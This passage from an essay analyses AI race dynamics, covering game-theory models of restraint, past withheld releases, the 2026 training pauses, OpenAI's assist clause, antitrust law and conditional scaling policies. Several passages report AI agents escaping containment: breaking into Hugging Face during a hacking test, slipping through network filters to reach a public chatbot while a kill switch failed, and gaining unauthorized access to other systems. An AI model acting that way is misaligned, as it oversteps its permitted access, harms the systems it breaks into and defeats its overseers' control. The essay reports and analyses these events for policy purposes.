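In the middle case, a leader at the threshold may let its rival catch up, and both then stay level with the threshold. The leader gives up its whole lead, which makes sense only because it expects the rival to stop there. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down when the rival never stops earns the leader 1.5 percent less than racing, which is enough to make it race.

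A leader whose AI is far above the threshold keeps racing, because its existing models would go on creating risk during a pause and safety would take too long to catch up for waiting to be worthwhile. This is a problem for the surgical pause, since a leader that puts off slowing down may reach a point where it no longer wants to.

The threshold in this model rises at a fixed rate, so the companies cannot make it rise faster by working on safety. They also count only their own lost profits. If they cared about everyone else's losses too, restraint would be easier to sustain.

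How cautious a leader can be also depends on its rival's hostility. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when countries use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is weak, that country does not use the technology unless it catches up, so the leader can take its time. The leader cannot count on this when the country behind is both capable and very hostile.

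### Hidden models and the chance of restraint

Fudenberg and Koh show that unreleased models make restraint harder because a company can race in secret and keep the lead it built even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

With the figures above, and future profits discounted at 50 percent a year, their formula implies that restraint can last if the delay is no more than about two months when the risk is 16 percent a year, or about 13 months when it is 20 percent. Outside evaluators who reported on unreleased models would shorten the delay, so Amodei's embedded evaluators could help even if they never stopped a training run, provided that competitors learned what they found.

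Here, companies learn from information that a rival is still holding back, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* they learn how close the rival is, which tempts them to cut precautions. An evaluator could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed speed without publishing exactly how capable its models are. Competitors would then know that the company is holding back but learn little about how close it is.

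### Whether cheaper compute or better safety methods help

Jensen and colleagues model companies that divide their compute between performance and safety. In their model, more capable systems are harder to make safe, and θ measures how much harder. If a company raises performance by 1 percent without doing more safety work, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by θ percent.

Suppose that performance and safety work both grow with the square root of compute, and that compute becomes so cheap that every company buys four times as much and divides it as before. Performance and safety work both double. The effect on risk depends on θ, which measures how quickly safety gets harder as AI improves. If θ is 1, the two doublings cancel and the risk stays the same. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster halve, so odds of 4:1 fall to 2:1 and the risk rises from 20 to 33 percent. When θ is above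 1, cheaper compute therefore makes the race more dangerous, and more expensive compute makes it safer.

If only one company gets cheap compute and its advantage is large enough, it can win easily and use the rest of its compute for safety, and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. A small advantage can raise the risk, so someone who wants the most responsible company to lead would have to give it a large one. Favouring the more careful company also works reliably only if it is much more careful than the others.

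In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to the period between AI that automates coding and AI that beats top experts at everything. In the model, three equal companies compete for a commercial prize, and each decides how much of its compute to put into capabilities research. A disaster caused by any of them ruins all three.

In Gan's model of a race between three companies, a company acting alone accepts one more month of delay only if it reduces accumulated hazard (for small risks, nearly the same as the probability of disaster) by at least 0.083. If a common rule delays all three companies equally, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the prize to a competitor, and a smaller part from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

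| Case | Length of the period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 28 | 53% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule without a limit | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project and set how much being early matters so that three companies would race at that speed. The model therefore assumes that companies race rather than explaining why. Its comparisons are more informative. If one company alone adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the others slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit than under the rule.

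Companies also go faster when safety improves. If they all had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, they would put 75 percent into capabilities research instead of 50, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would be 63 percent at the old speed, but 66 percent after companies sped up.

The model probably exaggerates this effect because it leaves out revenue from customers. With 25 percent of compute going to safety and 75 percent to capabilities research, none is left to serve customers, and no real company could operate that way for long.

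### Which assumptions fit AI in 2026

The American AI companies are nearly tied, and they overtake one another so often that the trailing ones are unlikely to drop out and the leader is unlikely to relax. Models of tied races predict high effort, and *Racing to the Precipice* predicts almost no safety. But the companies do spend something on safety, perhaps because customers and governments reward it, or because the companies would rather see a competitor succeed than a disaster happen.

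China has not dropped out either, although it is further behind. The patent models assume that the loser gets nothing, which is wrong for AI. Customers switch easily between models, a country can benefit from AI it did not invent, and a government may keep paying for research for military reasons when a company would stop.

Copying also keeps followers in the race, but it could make the leader less eager to hurry. In Gan's model, if every company immediately published all its capability findings, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Distillation and theft work like partial, delayed publication. As long as copying takes months, a leader still gains something by being first. Foreign copiers also would not be bound by an American rule.

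Most of the models leave out recursive self-improvement, which could make a small lead last and so raise the value of being first. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead decides the outcome. In Gan's model, doubling the prize's sensitivity to being early raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, and halving it lowers the chance to 49 percent. A leader would therefore find it easiest to slow down before anyone expects recursive self-improvement to settle the race, although Amodei and others think safety work achieves more later.

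The assumption that a disaster would also hit the losers fits an AI system that escapes control, but companies and governments disagree about how likely such an escape is. In the illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that puts the risk at 20 percent a year would hold back if its rival did too. A rival that puts the risk at 5 percent would race whatever the first company did, and the first company, knowing this, would race too.

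## What AI developers did when they were ahead

AI companies have held back finished models since 2019. In the early cases they kept a model from the public while continuing their own research, and they did not begin to interrupt training as well until 2026.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. At first it released only a version with less than a tenth of the parameters, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5, nearly nine months after the announcement.

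OpenAI used the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 to study misuse with four universities. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's news stories on a ten-point scale. The full model's stories scored 6.91, and those of the next largest version scored 6.72. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. It found no strong evidence of misuse, either because the caution worked or because there had been little danger.

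OpenAI lost its lead before it finished releasing GPT-2. By May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had trained a model of the same size. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. For the last eleven weeks of the delay, OpenAI was withholding a model that anyone could get a version of elsewhere. The delay did OpenAI little harm, because it had no product to sell yet and its researchers were free to work on GPT-3.

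### The chatbots before ChatGPT

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use the technology. Google refused, according to the Wall Street Journal, and they left to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google didn't open LaMDA to a small public test until August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

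Google's stated reasons for waiting were safety and accuracy. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that a company of Google's size risked its reputation more than a start-up did. Google used part of the time to train LaMDA to avoid harmful answers and to check facts against outside sources. But a good chatbot could threaten search advertising, which earned Google most of its money, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

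OpenAI gained the most from Google's delay. Google hurried after its "code red", and in February 2023 an error in an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contributed to a one-day fall of about $100 billion in its parent company's market value.

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, to avoid speeding up AI progress. It released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

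Anthropic's unreleased model was ahead of what the public could use, but it may not have been ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and which OpenAI also kept private. OpenAI then took the consumer market with ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model than GPT-4.

### Seven months of testing for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, about seven months after it finished training. More than 50 outside experts tried to make the model do harmful things, and one group tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI also trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for prohibited content.

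OpenAI also asked forecasters whether the launch would make competitors hurry. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would reduce the effect. OpenAI published this prediction on the day it launched the model.

OpenAI spent some of the seven months between training and releasing GPT-4 on ordinary product work, and its testing did not stop its partner Microsoft from putting an early version of the model into the search engine Bing in February 2023, where it threatened some users. Competitors took about a year after the launch to match GPT-4, so OpenAI kept its lead despite the wait.

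### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing because the model was skilled at hacking, and the members used it to repair their own software. In June Anthropic put another model, Fable 5, on general sale, but as of September it still did not sell Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, to the public.

Four months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had a model that it thought might be able to break into well-defended systems by itself. Anthropic's lead in hacking ability over its closest American rival was therefore probably about four months. OpenAI wrote in its cybersecurity action plan that such abilities were unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long.

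Glasswing's members gained most from the arrangement. Anthropic gave up sales but kept the model away from companies that might distill it.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On its research computers, OpenAI immediately stopped runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

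On August 7 OpenAI reported test results for its next model, Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose first version dates from 2023, requires safeguards during such a model's development as well as before its release. OpenAI therefore paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

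On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company had used the time to cut risky work off from the internet, attack its own defences and extend its monitoring. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity that triggered it.

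The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute that the monitored work needs. On chips that are already fully used, such work would run at

1 / 1.2 ≈ 83 percent

of its former speed. This cost continues after the pause, and it applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors.

The August measures were partly planned and partly a reaction. OpenAI had written the rule about Critical models years before it needed it. But its agents had also escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026).

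OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new rules. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted it to do more, and in a letter reprinted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he reminded the company of its 2025 promise to "halt further development" of AI at the Critical level until strong safeguards were in place. Mowshowitz welcomed the slowdown but saw no interest at OpenAI in a long pause, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, still intended to release Astra soon. OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, within five weeks of the test results, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

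OpenAI then stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand for Astra, not for safety reasons.

On September 20 an OpenAI agent escaped again during a training run. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. The pause ended on October 1.

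OpenAI changed several practices as a result. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, it called for a structured safety document before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In October it ended live internet access during frontier training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). By November it could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

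OpenAI was at most a few months ahead of its American competitors during these pauses, if it was ahead at all. The pauses gave those competitors perhaps a few weeks to catch up.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On November 30 Amodei announced four measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. It would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). And it was moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other safety work. Rojas's *Anthropic delays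 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) gives that figure and adds that existing products stayed on sale.

Amodei said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. But according to Sanders's letter, Anthropic and Meta reported after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also escaped their control. In September, Amodei had named the attack as a reason for slowing down. Anthropic chose the measures without a new accident forcing it to, but earlier accidents had helped persuade him.

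He called six weeks "very substantial," but research continues during those weeks, and Lifland's group estimates the actual delay at two or three days. Moving 100 people out of capabilities work might shrink the lead more, but nobody has published an estimate of that.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced a training delay, less than two weeks after it went public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A one-day rise can have other causes, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any sign of restraint drives shareholders away.

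### Whether the measures are too small or for show

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but thinks the November measures would slow the car only to 85, and he wants it to stop. He also objects that Amodei recommends waiting periods of 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt them alone. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

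Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind the measures. He thinks Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate," so the example it sets does not make up for how much it speeds up the AI race. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic by arguing that other developers would take its place if it left the race, and concludes that it should ask everyone to slow down but keep going itself until they do. But Anthropic could adopt a 60-day waiting period without leaving the race.

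Archimedes, another commenter, asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need its chips for the next stage of training them anyway, in which case the announcement would describe its normal schedule. Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception, and Afterimage argued that Anthropic would lose a lot of trust for a very small gain. RogerDearnaley pointed to the other sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as moving researchers.

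These replies make an outright lie unlikely, but Anthropic's schedule may have happened to make the delay a small sacrifice. The evaluators Anthropic has given access could settle this by comparing its plans from before the decision with how it used its chips from November to January. They could also check whether the staff who moved had really stopped improving capabilities.

### What made the companies hold back

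The table compares the cases. The leads are rough, and for 2026 they refer to American competitors.

| Case | Lead | Held back | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 3 to 6 months | Full model | Nearly 9 months | Chosen in advance |
| LaMDA, from 2021 | About 18 months | General public access | Nearly 2 years | Safety, reputation and probably commerce |
| Claude, 2022 | Uncertain | Release | About a year | Chosen in advance |
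| GPT-4, 2022–23 | About a year | Release | 7 months | Chosen in advance, with product work |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 4 months in hacking | General sale | At least 5 months | Chosen in advance |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | A few months at most | Some training and work on Astra | 2 weeks for some training, longer for other work | Incident and an existing rule |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A few months at most | Training and testing of its best models | Up to 11 days | Incident |
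| Anthropic, November 2026 | A few months at most | A pretraining run and new releases | At least 6 weeks | Chosen in advance, by its own account |

Companies that chose caution in advance mostly delayed releases. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is an exception, but it lets most research continue. OpenAI stopped a large part of its frontier research in September because an agent had escaped. The surgical pause requires a leader to stop research before anything has gone wrong, which no company has yet done on a large scale.

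OpenAI's rule about Critical models comes closest to a commitment to caution. A company that writes down in advance what it will do at a certain level of ability has less room to argue when it reaches that level. OpenAI followed its rule in August, but it kept the power to interpret the rule. Under the framework, its leadership can reject the internal safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

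### Who lost ground

Google and Anthropic missed the chance to release the first popular chatbot, which is the largest loss from caution in these cases. Neither fell behind permanently. Google had the highest score on Epoch AI's index in late 2025, and Anthropic was ahead commercially by September 2026. OpenAI kept its lead after holding back GPT-2 and GPT-4.

It is harder to judge how much the 2026 pauses set developers back. OpenAI wrote in August that its security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Anthropic seemed to be ahead by November, but it was already doing well before the pauses, so the pauses can't explain much of its success.

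These cases can't show that a long slowdown would be safe. In technical terms, the companies held back for months at most, and usually when they had a comfortable lead or little revenue at stake. A company that expected to lose everything by waiting would probably not have waited, and so would not appear in the table.

### Whether rivals slowed down in return

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the best example of one developer's restraint spreading to others. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model, and none had published the full version. Hugging Face and the team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute had adopted staged releases of their own. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, dropped a plan to publish his copy after talking to OpenAI. Within days, the Brown graduates published theirs, which made a full version available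 despite the other groups' cooperation.

Few people outside Anthropic knew in 2022 that it had a chatbot, so nobody could respond to its decision not to release it. Google's caution over LaMDA was better known, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway. After Mythos Preview, Zhipu and Moonshot continued to publish strong open-weight models.

The pauses of 2026 had some effect on what competitors said. In September, Siddiqui reports, Altman told his staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies. On the day of Anthropic's November announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further.

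OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and it did not respond to Anthropic's delay by delaying too. It has proposed that labs pass shared safety checks before they build more capable AI, and it wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It has not said where the limit should be or how a company would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

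Less demanding measures may spread more easily. Amodei notes that Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a statement issued that autumn, then advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

None of this is a fair test of whether rivals would follow a serious pause. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, too short for a competitor to decide to join it, and Anthropic's delay had been public for less than a week by early December. If Anthropic extends it in January, its competitors will have had time to respond, and their training schedules will show whether any did.

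## Pledges to assist a rival instead of competing with it

A company that pauses alone loses ground to the next company, but it would lose less if that company had promised to stop too. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its Charter, which it published in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory with no product to sell. OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

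OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The pledge is known as the assist clause, or the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI.

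### How the promise would lengthen a lead

Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B and six months ahead of company C. If A stops alone, B catches up in two months. If B has stopped competing and is helping A, the nearest rival is C, and A can stop for six months. If A instead slows to half speed, its lead lasts twelve months with B's help and four months without it.

How much such a pledge helps depends on how many companies are close behind. On Epoch AI's scores of May 2026, Google was about 2.4 months behind OpenAI, Anthropic 2.7 and Meta 3.7. If Google alone had stepped aside, Anthropic would have become the nearest rival, and OpenAI would have gained about ten days. If all three had stepped aside, the nearest rival would have been a Chinese developer, probably four to eight months behind. The clause would therefore add little to the lead unless several companies adopted it.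 A single withdrawal looks more useful in Gan's race model, because companies with fewer competitors hurry less.

The effect also depends on what B contributes. If its researchers and chips go into safety work, A gets more of that work done in each month of its slowdown. If they go into capabilities research, A's lead over C grows, but AGI arrives sooner. OpenAI promised to assist the project without specifying which kind of help it would give.

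### Who qualifies, and when

The Charter does not name anyone to judge whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, so OpenAI decides, and it can set the standard so high that no rival meets it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). No project qualifies as safety-conscious if that requires having solved those problems, though several do if it only requires taking them seriously.

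Under the pledge's wording, the rival must be safety-conscious but need not be safer than OpenAI. If OpenAI kept the promise literally, it could not refuse to help on the ground that it would do the job better.

Judging how close a rival is to AGI is just as difficult. OpenAI would have to forecast a competitor's progress without seeing its unreleased models. The competitor might exaggerate its progress to get help, or hide it to protect its secrets.

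The two-year window also works poorly in a close race. If Anthropic had a 55 percent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI were two months behind, OpenAI's own chance would be nearly as high. The clause could then be read as requiring OpenAI to step aside because Anthropic will probably get there first, or as not requiring it because Anthropic is hardly closer than OpenAI is. The clause is clear only when one project is far ahead, and the American companies have rarely been far apart. OpenAI makes such a lead less likely, since its Charter says it must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

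### What assisting would involve

OpenAI could lend its staff and computing power, share its safety research, or stop training frontier models and keep its methods secret. It would still have customers to serve, and perhaps chip contracts it could not easily transfer.

A company that pledges to assist a rival cannot hand over its staff without their consent. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The board was trying to replace its chief executive, not to carry out the assist clause in OpenAI's charter, but the episode shows two ways such an attempt could fail. The rival may not want the help, and the employees may prefer to work elsewhere.

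A smaller kind of assistance would be easier to arrange. The trailing company could delay its next training run and lend the leader security engineers while the leader tested its model.

### What competition law allows

A company can legally stop developing frontier models on its own, but agreeing with a competitor to stop creates legal risk, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Charter's "case-by-case agreements" could fall under section 1. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

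The companies' talk of slowing down led four paying subscribers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on September 18, 2026. The subscribers claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, reducing the value of AI subscriptions, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want triple damages and an injunction.

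Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no leaked documents and rely on public statements and press reports. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent. If a court accepts this reasoning, a company that publicly invoked the assist clause would give future plaintiffs the same kind of evidence.

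The companies are unlikely to get an exemption soon. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called their exemption request "moat-digging," meaning it would protect them from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

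The companies may not need an exemption for everything. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and joint research ventures that register with the government face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. These routes suit sharing safety research and security methods better than they suit a promise to stop competing. A trailing company would therefore be legally safest if it stopped on its own, announced why, and negotiated only the assistance.

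### What OpenAI owes its investors

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its main fiduciary duty was to humanity. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* recounts that, for several years, the company's commercial arm worked under a contract that put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. The directors generally decide how to weigh the two, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft had 27 percent, and employees and other investors owned the rest (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

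The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI about this change makes an exception for safety and security issues, on which directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. If helping a safer rival counts as a safety decision, OpenAI's directors have more freedom to do it than an ordinary company's directors would. If it counts as business strategy, they may weigh the mission against investors' losses. OpenAI has not said publicly how broadly it interprets the exception.

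Even the Foundation would lose money. It has the right to receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, warns that this could lead the Foundation to favour speed over caution. The statement also points out that shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the board in a year by a two-thirds vote. Directors who gave up the race could therefore lose their seats.

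### Why both rivals would refuse

Suppose B is behind A, and B thinks that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and A's has a 60 percent chance. Suppose also that only the first system matters and that B would overtake A with probability w if it kept racing. B then puts the overall chance of a safe outcome at

0.6 + 0.2w.

If B stops and helps, A can take more time, which raises its chance of success by some amount g. B should help whenever g is larger than 0.2w.

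In an even race w is one half, so B's help has to make A's system at least 10 percentage points safer. If B has only a 10 percent chance of overtaking A, 2 points are enough. A company will therefore find the promise easiest to keep when it is far behind, but its withdrawal then doesn't increase the leader's margin over closer rivals. The promise would matter most in a close race, but there A makes the same calculation about helping B, and each company waits for the other to step aside.

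But if B's racing can't stop A from finishing, continuing to race means that both systems have to be safe, which is less likely than A's alone being safe. B should then stop even if its help would do nothing for A. Each company's refusal therefore depends on believing that it can win, and that winning would let it contain whatever its rival builds.

OpenAI and Anthropic have particular reasons to distrust each other. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI partly over its approach to safety. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames this split for much of the race towards more powerful models.

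### The clause since 2024

When OpenAI proposed its restructuring in December 2024, it did not say whether the new company would keep the Charter. The California agreement settled part of this question by requiring the new company to publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got."

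Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI had renewed its promise to assist a rival instead of competing with it, but that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute under OpenAI's agreement with California. The state would have a strong case if OpenAI took the Charter off its website, and a weaker one if OpenAI left it there but ignored the promise.

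OpenAI's Charter was still on its site when Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published a new list on April 26 with five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The list omits the assist clause, as Desmarais (2026) noticed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but he doesn't mention the clause. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the same five principles as the guide to its work.

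The closest replacement for the pledge is a sentence in the passage on resilience. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" until they have solved serious safety problems well enough to proceed. This covers a joint slowdown, but it would not require OpenAI to stop competing.

Altman's other writing suggests a reason for dropping the clause. He wants many people to have powerful AI, and compared AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold. If every company behind the leader stopped and helped it, one project would hold that power. Anyone who fears that a leader would abuse its position has the same objection. The clause therefore needs some answer to who controls the winning project, and OpenAI's only answer was that the project be "value-aligned."

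By late 2026 critics could reasonably argue that the trigger had been met. Altman had said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and by autumn 2026 that date was less than two years away. Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company, seemed to be slightly ahead. Pachocki had warned of much the same situation that OpenAI had feared in 2018.

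The case is weaker than it looks because a company can set a target without expecting an even chance of meeting it, and an automated researcher might still not outperform people at most valuable work. Anthropic's lead was too small to show that it would reach that point first, and its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission, due that autumn, that it still held to the commitment, and to describe how it was preparing to carry it out. Not For Private Gain did not claim that OpenAI must step aside.

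### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

Under the assist clause, a company should do more for safety when a rival makes progress. Under newer policies, it may do less if a rival is careless, or may do more only if its rivals do the same.

| Policy | Condition | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | Stop competing and help |
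| Anthropic's first scaling policy, 2023 | It cannot protect its next model adequately | Pause, whatever rivals do |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly loosen its own requirements |
| Anthropic's current scaling policy, 2026 | It is confident that relevant rivals follow strict safety recommendations | Aim to follow them too |

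OpenAI added the provision on rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. OpenAI promised that before loosening a requirement it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions help, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. If several companies had such a provision, one careless release could give all of them a reason to loosen their requirements.

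Anthropic made its pledge to pause conditional in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's 2023 policy had committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

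Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An appendix contains commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that its competitors are following the recommendations. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and it paused in November.

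People who follow the policy disagree about how much changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise its main commitments if others did not match them. A critic on LessWrong replies that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and calls the change "massive." The critic is more convincing. Anthropic could always have rewritten the old policy, but it would have had to do so publicly, just when the policy required it to stop. Under the new policy, a lack of confidence about its competitors is enough for it to go ahead.

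One part of the February version comes close to promising that Anthropic would use a lead to be more cautious. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's leaders judge both conditions, and because leads are a few months at most, they could honestly doubt that the company was ahead.

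Conditional promises can also have no effect. If OpenAI and Anthropic each promise to follow strict rules once they are confident that the other does, both keep their word whether they both follow the rules or both ignore them. For the rules to take effect, one company has to go first, or an outsider has to verify that both are starting together.

### What would make a pledge credible

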